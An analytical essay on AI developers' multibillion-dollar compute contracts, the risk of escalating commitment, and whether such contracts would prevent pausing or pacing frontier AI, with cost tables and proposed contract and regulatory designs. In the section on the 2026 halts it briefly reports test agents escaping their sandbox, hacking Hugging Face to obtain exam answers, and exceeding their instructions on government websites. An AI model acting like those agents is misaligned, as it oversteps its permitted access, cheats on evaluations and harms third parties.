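In September 2025, Nvidia agreed in outline to invest $100bn in OpenAI. By January 2026, Nvidia's executives had grown uneasy about the size of the deal and about OpenAI's spending, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nvidia’s $100 Billion OpenAI Bet Shrinks and Signals a New Phase* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied any friction but said the investment would be "nothing like" $100bn. The smaller investment also reportedly no longer depended on how much capacity OpenAI brought into use, so OpenAI lost one incentive to keep building as well as a large source of money.

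In August 2026 Nvidia gave a guarantee for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for up to 20 years from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The guarantee helps SB Energy borrow because Nvidia will cover certain rent and power payments, and the value of parts of the site, if OpenAI defaults. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% in a day when investors heard that it might guarantee $250bn. Nvidia then reduced the sum to less than $120bn and finally to $105bn.

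Investors seem to have made Nvidia more careful, but the project did not shrink, and the campus could still reach 8 gigawatts. At Nvidia's estimate of $50bn to $60bn per gigawatt, that would cost $400bn to $480bn. OpenAI may never use all of it, because only the first 800 megawatts can rely largely on existing power equipment. The later stages need new power plants and transmission lines, which leaves time to stop if the lease allows it.

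OpenAI's deal with Microsoft shows that companies can change a signed agreement when both have something to gain. OpenAI wanted to sell its services through other clouds, especially that of Amazon, which was offering to invest up to $50bn. Microsoft considered suing OpenAI and Amazon in March, according to Exame. It settled instead, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* reports that Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from its Copilot assistant. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so a long court case could have damaged its investment.

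This is encouraging for a developer that might need easier terms from a supplier that owns part of it. OpenAI gained the freedom to buy from more suppliers, but the published accounts mention no reduction in the $250bn it had promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud. A supplier might be much less willing to give up payments for capacity it has already built than to let a developer buy elsewhere.

Lenders stopped OpenAI from building its own data centres in 2025. After OpenAI announced the Stargate infrastructure project that January, its staff searched the country for sites. They then found that OpenAI would have to pay far more to borrow than a safer tenant such as Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts together instead. At a site in Milam County, Texas, which OpenAI had hoped to build itself, SB Energy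 took over construction while OpenAI kept control of the design.

The lenders' doubts changed who owned the buildings but did not reduce OpenAI's demand for compute. Renting may have made it harder to stop, since an owner can abandon a half-built site, while a tenant may owe rent for years. OpenAI's retreat from ownership was also temporary. In July 2026 it announced an initial $20bn investment in a site in Georgia, the first where it is the lead designer and developer. It has bought the land and paid the local utility an undisclosed sum to reserve 3.2 gigawatts of power, which will arrive between 2028 and 2032.

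Microsoft's exit from its Oracle deal is the only case here of a large buyer giving up compute it was already renting. The hardware was ageing and was reportedly linked to the AI assistant in Microsoft's Bing search engine. ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) reports that newer agreements between the two companies will probably continue. Leaving may have been easy because Oracle could find another customer. Oracle has said that customers renewing contracts for four-year-old equipment were paying 20% more than they had at first.

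Microsoft also stayed in the market. It was reviewing its contracts with smaller cloud companies and turning down projects it considered risky, but its commitments to such companies still grew from $60bn to $80bn in a year. It was choosing among projects, as Adner and Levinthal would expect of a company that manages its investments as options. It could do this partly because it buys from many suppliers and earns large profits from other businesses.

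In most of these cases, a supplier, a lender or a very rich customer pulled back, usually before signing anything. OpenAI's setbacks mostly changed where its compute would come from and who would pay for it. These cases are weak evidence that a frontier developer can cut back after bad news.

### Escalation or a reasonable bet?

OpenAI may be escalating its commitment, since it raised its compute plan after it had missed its targets and senior people had questioned the spending. It raised its revenue forecast at the same time, by about the proportion needed to justify the larger plan. Altman had announced the $1.4tn in public and had a reputation to protect, while Friar and the board members had less of their own credibility at stake in judging the plan. This resembles Staw's comparison between people who chose a project and people who inherited it.

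On this view, OpenAI's easy access to money hid the problem. It raised $122bn in March 2026, shortly before the reports of missed targets, so weak sales did not force it to choose between projects. In its July forecast, OpenAI still expects spending to exceed revenue by $278bn over five years. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* breaks this down into $840bn of revenue, $856bn of spending on compute and infrastructure, and $262bn of other spending. If costs did not change, the gap would be $362bn with revenue 10% lower and $446bn with revenue 20% lower, which is how far revenue fell short of November's internal outlook. Investors willing to cover gaps of that size could keep an unsound plan going for years.

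However, the comparison with Staw's experiment is imperfect because Staw assigned responsibility at random, whereas a chief financial officer's job is to worry about bills. Friar's doubts may only show that she was doing that job well, not that Altman was defending an old decision.

The argument that the compute plans were a reasonable bet rests on sales. OpenAI's revenue was expected to grow from a reported $13bn in 2025 to $35bn in 2026, more than the company had earlier forecast. In September it still considered itself very short of compute, according to a New York Times report cited by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. Huang said that Nvidia's suppliers could meet only about 70% of demand. With supply this short, a developer that skipped an order after a few weak months might wait a long time for another chance. Anthropic had ordered more cautiously and then had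 to pay a high price for short-term capacity.

A company can run out of compute while losing money on each sale, though, so a shortage doesn't prove that customers will pay what the compute costs. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, and it has cut prices for those who do pay. Research can also use up whatever compute is left over. Anthropic's shortage is better evidence of profitable demand, because its revenue exceeded its compute bill by a wide margin.

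On the evidence so far, OpenAI's July increase clearly meets only one of the three conditions. Its leaders knew about the bad news, but revenue soon grew by half, and nothing public shows that past spending motivated the new orders, so the increase is better described as a risky bet than as escalation. By December the bet looked worse, and Hindustan Times still put the compute commitments at about $750bn, but OpenAI had not had long to respond to two flat months.

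### What would tell them apart?

After disappointing sales, a developer that is betting on demand should lower its forecast and, when it is next free to choose, order less compute than it had planned. One that is escalating will keep or raise its long-range forecast and order at least as much as planned. Total spending won't show which is happening, because it will rise for years as suppliers deliver what developers have already ordered.

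Suppose a developer expects $20bn of sales in a quarter and plans to order another $40bn of compute if it reaches that figure. It sells only $15bn. If it then orders $30bn, it is still expanding but has responded to the news. If it orders $45bn and says that sales will catch up by 2030, it might be right. If it does the same after three more disappointing quarters, it is much harder to believe that it is making a reasonable bet.

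This comparison works only when compute is fairly easy to get. During a shortage, a developer might sensibly keep its place in the queue despite weak sales. Outsiders also need forecasts the company recorded before it knew the results, along with the date and size of each new order. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, which should reveal some of this. OpenAI doesn't have to, and it doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027.

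OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105bn for 2027, an average of about $26bn a quarter, which is roughly double its rate in November. If sales in the first half of 2027 fall well short of that, the orders it signs next will be early evidence of its motives, and better evidence than the July increase.

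## Would compute commitments prevent a developer from pausing?

Anthropic's compute contracts require it to pay for machines but don't require it to use them, so it could stop a training run immediately without breaching those contracts. Whether its commitments could prevent a pause depends on how much revenue the pause would cost and how long it would last.

The answer also depends on what the company stops. A pause is a deliberate halt to a specified activity, such as a release or a training run. Pacing, the word many AI developers now use for their own proposals, means slowing AI progress without a full halt.

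### Five things a developer could stop

| Act | Payments that continue | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | All of them | What the new model would have earned, and customers who won't wait |
| Stopping one training run | All of them | None now, and some later if the model arrives late |
| Halting all larger training | All those already promised | Little at first, then customers who leave for better models |
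| Cancelling construction | Rent and minimum payments already promised, or a charge for ending them | None now, but the site's future sales |
| Ending service | All of them, and perhaps refunds | All of it, at once |

Delaying a release costs a developer fairly little because its older models stay on sale. The delay may also do little to slow research, since the developer's staff can use the finished model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun to address this with an experimental rule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

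Stopping one training run is cheap too. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about $140m of compute, compared with Anthropic's total compute bill of about $10bn a quarter. The developer can also move the chips straight to other work.

Halting all larger training runs is closer to what most people mean by a pause. But Anthropic's models have improved a good deal through better methods and data, which researchers can develop in smaller runs. A halt on only the largest runs would therefore slow progress but not stop it.

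Cancelling construction is the only one of the five that would force a developer to renegotiate its supplier contracts or pay to end them. It is also slow to take effect, because Anthropic orders compute so far ahead that cancelling a site today would barely change what it can train next year.

Ending service is by far the most expensive way to pause. Observer reports that customers who pay by use supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that income would stop as soon as service ended. A developer might have to end service if a model already on sale proved dangerous, though it could withdraw that model and keep selling others.

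### What would a year's halt cost Anthropic?

Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough estimate of whether its commitments would prevent a pause. It has to pay $70.7bn under purchase commitments and leases in the year to 30 September 2027. At the start of that year it had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Its revenue was about $17bn in the latest quarter, equivalent to $68bn a year.

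The table shows the author's own illustrative calculation, in billions of dollars, which adds a year's revenue to the $146.6bn and subtracts the $70.7bn. In every row Anthropic starts no new training, and in the last row it also stops selling. The payments are the same in every row because halting training doesn't cancel them.

| Sales during the year | Revenue | Left on 30 September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
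| Stay at 17 a quarter | 68.0 | 143.9 |
| Fall by 10% every quarter | 52.6 | 128.5 |
| Fall by 25% every quarter | 34.9 | 110.8 |
| Fall by 50% every quarter | 15.9 | 91.8 |
| Stop completely | 0 | 75.9 |

Anthropic could meet the year's compute payments without selling anything and still have about half of its money. It also expected to receive about $104.8bn after fees from the November share sale, which included the public offering and a private sale to its partners, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That would raise every figure in the last column by that amount, less the portion Anthropic will use to pay tax on its employees' share awards.

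The table leaves out wages, fees to the companies that resell Claude, and other running costs. If these come to 27% of current revenue, they total roughly $18bn a year. The reselling fees would fall if sales fell.

Banks might also withdraw their credit in a crisis. thezvi reports that Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so about $15bn of the $146.6bn may be credit lines. Without that credit, and if the other costs continued in full, the $75.9bn in the last row would fall to about $43bn, or $147bn including the share sale.

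The estimate also omits costs that would make a halt more expensive, including refunds, lawsuits, taxes and any lease interest outside the $70.7bn. It omits possible savings too. For example, Anthropic could leave its SpaceXAI contract during 2027, which would reduce the cost of a halt if the $70.7bn includes those payments.

A longer halt is much harder to afford because the payments grow. Anthropic's first amended filing listed about $447.5bn due by the end of 2030. Suppose its annual sales stay at $68bn until then and its other annual costs stay at $18bn. Over those four and a quarter years, it would take in $289bn and spend about $526bn. September's liquidity and the share sale total about $251bn, enough to cover the gap with roughly $15bn left, or almost nothing without the credit lines. If sales were 10% lower throughout, Anthropic would be about $14bn short. If it sold nothing, it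 would run out of money around the end of 2028.

So Anthropic can afford to halt training for a year, but a halt of several years would depend on its sales holding up. Its contracts also remove most of the savings from stopping. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left in the first half of 2026 after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. It spent much of that on research compute. A developer that could hand back its research machines would become very profitable for a while if it stopped training, but Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of its own. If sales stayed flat, the $70.7bn alone would come to 104% of its revenue.

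OpenAI has less financial room to pause. It expects revenue of $105bn in 2027 and expects to burn $40bn in cash, which implies spending of about $145bn. If sales stayed at November's rate of $50bn a year and it spent as planned, the $130bn it had in September would last about 16 months. With no sales, it would last about 11. OpenAI could presumably cut some of that spending, but outsiders can't tell how much because most of its exit terms are secret.

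### Would customers use the freed machines?

Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Free access to Claude accounted for the small remainder. Anthropic could therefore double its serving capacity without adding chips by moving about 40% of its research compute.

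Anthropic will also receive many more chips. The $70.7bn due by September 2027 is over 75% more than a year of compute would cost at the latest quarterly rate. If Anthropic halted larger training, it would need enough customer demand to use both the new chips and those freed from training. For compute to stay at 58% of revenue, as in the September quarter, revenue would have to grow by about 25% every quarter for a year. That is fast, but revenue grew by 47% even in the disappointing September quarter.

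If Anthropic cancelled a training run, customers would probably use a good part of the freed capacity at first, since Anthropic has been short of compute. It could use those chips for requests that it would otherwise turn away or serve slowly.

The demand might not last if rivals kept improving. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. The weak third quarter may be an early example of demand falling this way. thezvi thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI that quarter partly because users disliked several of its models, and that the better-received Opus 5.5 would probably bring growth back. If that is right, customers wanted Claude specifically, rather than just any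 model, and a year without a new model would drive some of them away.

Anthropic could also cut its prices. Once it has committed to paying for a machine, serving one more request on it costs very little, so selling at a low price is better than leaving the chip idle. Lower prices would fill more of the machines but bring in less revenue from each, when the company needs more to cover its rising payments.

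Research could use the remaining compute, but some of that research would make the next models more capable. To slow progress, a pause would therefore have to limit the size of training runs, how much compute research could use, and what research could use it for.

### Debts, demand or rivals?

People who doubt that developers will slow down disagree about what prevents it, and some point to money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says enormous economic and geopolitical stakes weigh against a slowdown. It describes building AI infrastructure as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares.

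That gives many people a reason to oppose a slowdown, including politicians whose voters would lose savings. It is less clear how it would force a developer to train a model. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, and the company has enough money for a year. A low share price would hurt Anthropic most when it next needed to raise capital, which on the figures above could be years away if sales hold. Debts and valuations are therefore a stronger barrier to a long halt than to a short one, and stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

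A more optimistic view is that people would keep using more AI during a slowdown, so spending on compute would continue and the contracts would not conflict with pacing. Anthropic's forecast supports this view. CNA reports that the company told investors future demand would be limited mainly by the supply of compute. thezvi put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800bn and expected it to need more. But neither was forecasting what would happen if models stopped improving. Businesses are still learning to use the models they have, so use could grow for some time, but part of today's demand surely comes from customers who expect the next model to do more.

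The demand argument works best if every developer slows down together, because customers who want a better model then can't get one from a competitor. If Anthropic paused alone, its sales might fall while total use of AI kept growing, and its suppliers would still expect payment.

For this reason, many people inside the industry regard competition, not contracts, as the main barrier. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on pacing. They argued that no company or country can slow the pace alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. US developers and policymakers also fear that slowing alone would give China the lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the industry to a gold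 rush, in which "commercial rivals rarely hold back". It also gives the example of Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

Anthropic has made the competition argument several times. In a June 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, it proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models, and said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. thezvi interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that the company won't slow frontier development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. In the filing, Anthropic also presents the use of AI to improve AI as central to its business, and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it.

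The most detailed version is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which states that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the other two needed coordination, some of it legally difficult without government support.

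Amodei thought that developers could gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability by slowing down together, without losing their commercial advantage. He hoped that if they spent this time on safety research, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This reasoning leaves out their compute contracts. Even if every developer slowed down at the same rate and none lost customers to another, each would still have to pay for capacity it had ordered in the expectation of faster growth.

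In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also reports that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

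It is unclear what evidence would trigger the promise to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would know that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop. Adner and Levinthal saw the same difficulty in ordinary projects, where managers can always run one more test. The promise would be easier to believe if Anthropic had publicly specified which test results would oblige it to act and when it would check them.

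Anthropic's view of competition may be sincere, but it is also convenient for a company with $900.9bn of commitments, which can support a slowdown in principle and keep growing until others agree. There is evidence for the view, however. Amodei says leading American developers are no more than a few months apart in most cases, so a company that stopped for a year would probably fall behind all of its main rivals.

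The effects of competition and contracts also compound each other. A developer that stopped would lose revenue at a rate that depends on its rivals, and its contracts limit how much revenue it can lose before it runs out of money. Suppose competition cut Anthropic's sales to half their present level and they stayed there. With no commitments, it could shrink its research to match. With its present commitments and other costs, it would be about $130bn short by the end of 2030.

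### The halts of 2026

Several developers did stop something in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) it was testing had escaped their test environment. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to a cybersecurity exam.

On 7 August OpenAI paused any activity on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later it announced that it had stopped testing models for two weeks and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on only some of its latest models, and kept doing smaller runs to study how the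 models behaved.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models as a safeguard added about 20% to the compute needed for the monitored work. This modestly supports the view that spending would continue under a slowdown, because careful development also needs chips.

OpenAI's sales did not suffer at first. It launched GPT-6 in September, and its revenue for the quarter rose by about 50%. As far as anyone has reported, the pause did not require it to leave a compute contract either. A developer can evidently stop important training for several weeks while it owes suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

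On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of poor results in safety tests.

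Shelving a model may have been more expensive than pausing a training run. OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn, when GPT-6.1 Astra would have been new, though nobody can know how well it would have sold. OpenAI shelved the model while trying to raise money from investors, which counts against the idea that a developer always puts its valuation first. Altman also attributed the delay of OpenAI's public share sale to safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, though a company with unsettled finances might have had other reasons to wait.

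Anthropic withdrew some of its models in June 2026 because of US export restrictions, so the case is little evidence of whether it would give up sales by choice. The withdrawal was a partial version of ending service, the most expensive act in the table above, yet the company's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter. This suggests that a developer can survive losing some of its models for a time.

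Anthropic's delay in training its next model is better evidence because the company chose it. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, due to begin that month, would start in January at the earliest. No security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. The company has also moved dozens of people from training and serving to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100 to that work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

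Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Share prices move for many reasons, and the essay announcing the delay also set out Amodei's ideas for regulation, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. But if shareholders force developers to train as fast as possible, we would expect the shares to have fallen, especially 11 days after they began trading.

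Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is less substantial relative to the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all improvement stopped for six weeks and then resumed at that rate, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before the acceleration. Research has not stopped, so the actual slowdown is probably smaller.

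The delay shows that Anthropic will slow one part of its work without waiting for its rivals, which goes beyond what it committed to in September. But a few weeks is too short to lose many customers, and the company's contracts have little bearing on the delay, since it pays for the same machines either way. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Waiting several more months while OpenAI or Google released better models would cost Anthropic far more, and would be a real test of whether it can afford to slow down alone.

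## What would make stopping or slowing affordable?

Anthropic could sustain its six-week training delay without outside help. A longer halt might fail because managers misread the evidence, payments continue, or customers leave for a rival. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. For example, a developer with rational managers would still owe Google its minimum payment, and one with no payment commitments could still lose its customers.

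### Deciding in advance when to stop

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested six techniques for making people respond better to evidence that an investment is failing. According to Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, three of them reduced how much people invested after bad results: having people set a minimum target below which they would change course, making failure less threatening, and leading people to expect that others would judge how they made the decision. People who expected others to judge the outcome of their first investment invested more. Writing out the pros and cons of each option was not among the techniques that worked.

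The finding about accountability is now doubtful. Later researchers repeated that part of the study with materials as close as possible to the originals and found no effect from either kind of accountability. They found none again with more participants and stronger instructions. They did not retest minimum targets, so the evidence for that technique is unchanged.

A 1997 study by Boulding and others looked at decisions about failing new products. Fixing a stopping rule beforehand and handing the later decision to someone else worked best. Better information didn't help, because managers distorted it to justify carrying on. Information helped more in an experiment by Pala and colleagues, in which students backed a supermarket's discount strategy and then learned that it was doing badly. Students given no further help invested an average of €624,000 of a possible €1m, while those also given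 a diagram of the causes at work invested €433,000. A plain list of the same factors reduced investment almost as much.

A board that buys compute could set a stopping rule in advance, such as cutting the next order by 25% if sales miss the forecast twice in a row. Adner and Levinthal doubted that a whole company could hold itself to such a rule, so someone other than the chief executive would have to enforce it. At Anthropic, the trust that elects four of the seven directors could in principle enforce one.

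### Should someone else decide?

Staw and Ross recommended changing the decision maker partway through a project, and reassuring managers that a failed decision had been reasonable when they made it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested both ideas on 123 employees of an international engineering firm. The employees read that their division had approved $100,000 to win a sale and spent $60,000 of it, but that the customer would probably choose a competitor. They could keep the remaining $40,000 or spend it for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000, an average return of only $20,000.

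Half the employees read that they had approved the original spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had approved it. The scenario also either praised or criticised the judgement behind the spending. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| | Scenario praised the judgement | Scenario criticised it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee had approved the spending | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
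| Predecessor had approved it | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Changing the decision maker helped only when the company praised the earlier judgement. Across both kinds of feedback, 30 of the 60 people responsible for the spending continued, compared with 26 of the 58 who were not, a small difference. Reassurance backfired by making the people responsible see less risk in continuing, and they continued more often.

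Barton and colleagues concluded that a company might do better to keep the original manager and be blunt about the bad results. But their scenarios also described stopping differently. Employees who were praised could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while those who were criticised had to "accept a loss" of $60,000, so the wording may have caused part of the difference in results. The result also seems to contradict Simonson and Staw, who found that making failure less threatening reduced investment. One possible explanation is that praising a manager's judgement also makes the project look better. A board could promise not to punish a manager for stopping without saying that the project had been a good idea.

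Records from real companies give more support to changing the leader. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Bad loans did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the banks had dismissed the people responsible for the losses.

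Chulkov and Barron (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*, studied 3,061 US companies over about 25 years. Companies were more likely to report closing or selling an operation just after a chief executive resigned, retired early or was fired. Planned successions had no clear effect. This pattern fits the idea that new leaders stop projects their predecessors could not. It also fits Chulkov and Barron's model, in which chief executives hide a failing project and leave before anyone finds out. If the model is right, the hidden failure causes the departure, and a board that replaced a chief executive for no particular reason might gain nothing.

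Indian banks provide a cleaner test, because some of their chief executives had to leave at a fixed retirement age, however well the bank was doing. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* reports that their successors set aside more for future bad loans and lent less. The change of leader therefore seems to have caused the change of policy. The new policy wasn't necessarily better, since a new chief executive can blame early losses on the old one and so has a reason to exaggerate them.

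AI developers are unlikely to use this remedy in full. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, and one of them runs the company. A milder version would let directors who had not approved the last compute order decide on the next. They would be freer to cut that order, but the company would still owe the same amount for everything it had already ordered.

### Contracts with a way out

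Each kind of exit from a contract has a price. A developer has to negotiate cheap exits before it signs, because the supplier has little reason afterwards to give up money it is owed.

The simplest way to make stopping or slowing affordable is a right to leave a contract at short notice. Anthropic has this right in its SpaceXAI contract, but the arrangement leaves its compute supply uncertain. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the right because "we might need the compute back at some point", as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports. He added that a renewal could cost more or less, or might not happen.

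A supplier that doesn't want its machines back would instead charge for the risk that the customer leaves early. Suppose it needs $6bn from a set of machines over five years, or $100m a month, and sees a 20% chance that the customer will leave halfway through. If nobody else would rent the machines, the supplier can expect 54 months of rent instead of 60, so it has to charge about $111m a month. If another customer would pay half the rent, about $105m is enough. At the higher price, the developer would pay an extra $333m over the first 30 months for the right to leave then and avoid another $3bn in rent. That could be a good bargain, but the premium would rise if suppliers expected many customers to leave at once, as might happen in an industry-wide slowdown.

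Contracts can also make payment conditional. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Google can leave a deal with SpaceX, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX misses a September delivery date. Such conditions protect a buyer whose supplier fails. A developer that wanted to stay free to slow down would need a different condition, such as one that delays rent on a second building until outside evaluators have approved the model to be trained there.

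Lenders would dislike that condition because they rely on the developer's promise to pay. The riskiest debt in Broadcom's June deal carried 2.75 percentage points more interest than the guaranteed debt. If lenders asked for the same premium to accept a safety condition, interest on the later $63bn deal would rise by about $1.7bn a year. They might ask for more, or refuse to lend.

A right to relet capacity reduces a developer's exit cost while the supplier is still paid in full. If a developer owes $10bn for machines it no longer wants and can relet them for $6bn, leaving costs it $4bn. The supplier would then have to compete with the developer for tenants. Reletting could also defeat the purpose of a pause, since the most likely tenant is a rival that wants to train its own models. The contract could restrict tenants to running finished models, but that would lower the rent.

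The last design suspends payments when a regulator orders a halt. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from doing what it promised. Such a clause might not help here, because an order to stop training doesn't prevent a developer from paying, or from using the machines to serve customers. A clause written specifically for a halt could reduce the rent to the interest on the supplier's debt and add the missed months to the end of the lease.

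On $10bn of chips financed over five years at 6%, full rent would be about $2.4bn a year and first-year interest about $0.6bn. If the developer paid only interest during a one-year halt at the start, it would postpone about $1.8bn of payments. The lender would still be owed the full $10bn at the end of that year, secured on older chips, so it would want a higher rate or a bigger guarantee from the start.

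Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw some models in June. There are no reports that any compute supplier reduced its charges as a result.

No published account of an AI compute contract describes a clause triggered by safety findings. The reported exits depend on a supplier's failure, a default, a lack of financing or permits, or notice alone. The SpaceXAI contract comes closest in practice, because either side can end it by giving notice without stating a reason, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes. Secret contracts, including most of OpenAI's, could contain a safety clause.

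Suppliers have a good reason to resist a contract clause that lets a developer cancel or delay orders because of a safety problem. A developer that had ordered too much could use such a problem as an excuse, so a supplier would want an outsider to judge whether it was real. That judgment would decide which side lost billions of dollars, so both would have a reason to pressure the outsider.

A smaller change would be easier to agree on. Anthropic pays more interest on Broadcom's convertible notes when its revenue is lower than expected. The two companies could agree not to count revenue lost to a halt ordered by a regulator, which would remove one penalty for slowing down but leave the rent unchanged.

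### Rules for every developer

Cheaper exits would not stop customers leaving for a better model. For that, a developer needs its rivals to slow down as well.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to help create them. Nolan reports that its signers included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now, so by itself it doesn't reduce what a developer would lose by slowing. But reliable ways to verify a slowdown would let each developer see that its rivals had slowed too.

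In November, Amodei proposed a more definite measure as one of his five principles for legislation, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

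Anthropic's contracts would do little to stop it from following this rule. It would still have to pay suppliers and landlords what it owes them, which averages about $17bn per 90 days in the year to September 2027. The rule as reported restricts only one use of a new model, so the company could presumably sell the model in the meantime. At its latest rate, it would take in about $17bn over 90 days.

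The effect on progress is harder to judge. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months. The best model its researchers can use is then three months old on average without a wait, and about six months old with a 90-day wait. The extra three months would slow research a lot if each model were much better at research than the last, and very little otherwise.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four stronger rules the US government could impose on domestic developers. It recommends choosing either the rule on shares of compute or the rule on older models, on the view that one is enough. The table shows what each rule would mean for machines a developer has already agreed to pay for.

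| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | For example, all compute must serve outside customers | Machines that customers don't need stand idle |
| Shares of compute | For example, at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results | Most machines need paying customers |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | No direct limit on their use |
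| Risk limit | Outside assessors must judge a developer's risk to be below a ceiling | Safer methods may need more machines |

AI Futures Project designed the shares of compute partly so that developers could keep earning money. It doesn't discuss developers' compute contracts, though, and they would still owe fixed payments under all four rules unless a contract or the law said otherwise.

A 70% rule would affect Anthropic far more than a waiting period. In the first half of 2026, paying and free users accounted for about a third of its compute use. If their use didn't grow, Anthropic could run only about half of its machines, because that third would have to make up 70% of the compute running. Its latest compute bill was $10bn a quarter, so about $5bn of that would go to idle machines. It could avoid this by doubling the use of its models, but every other developer would be trying to do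 the same, and prices would probably fall.

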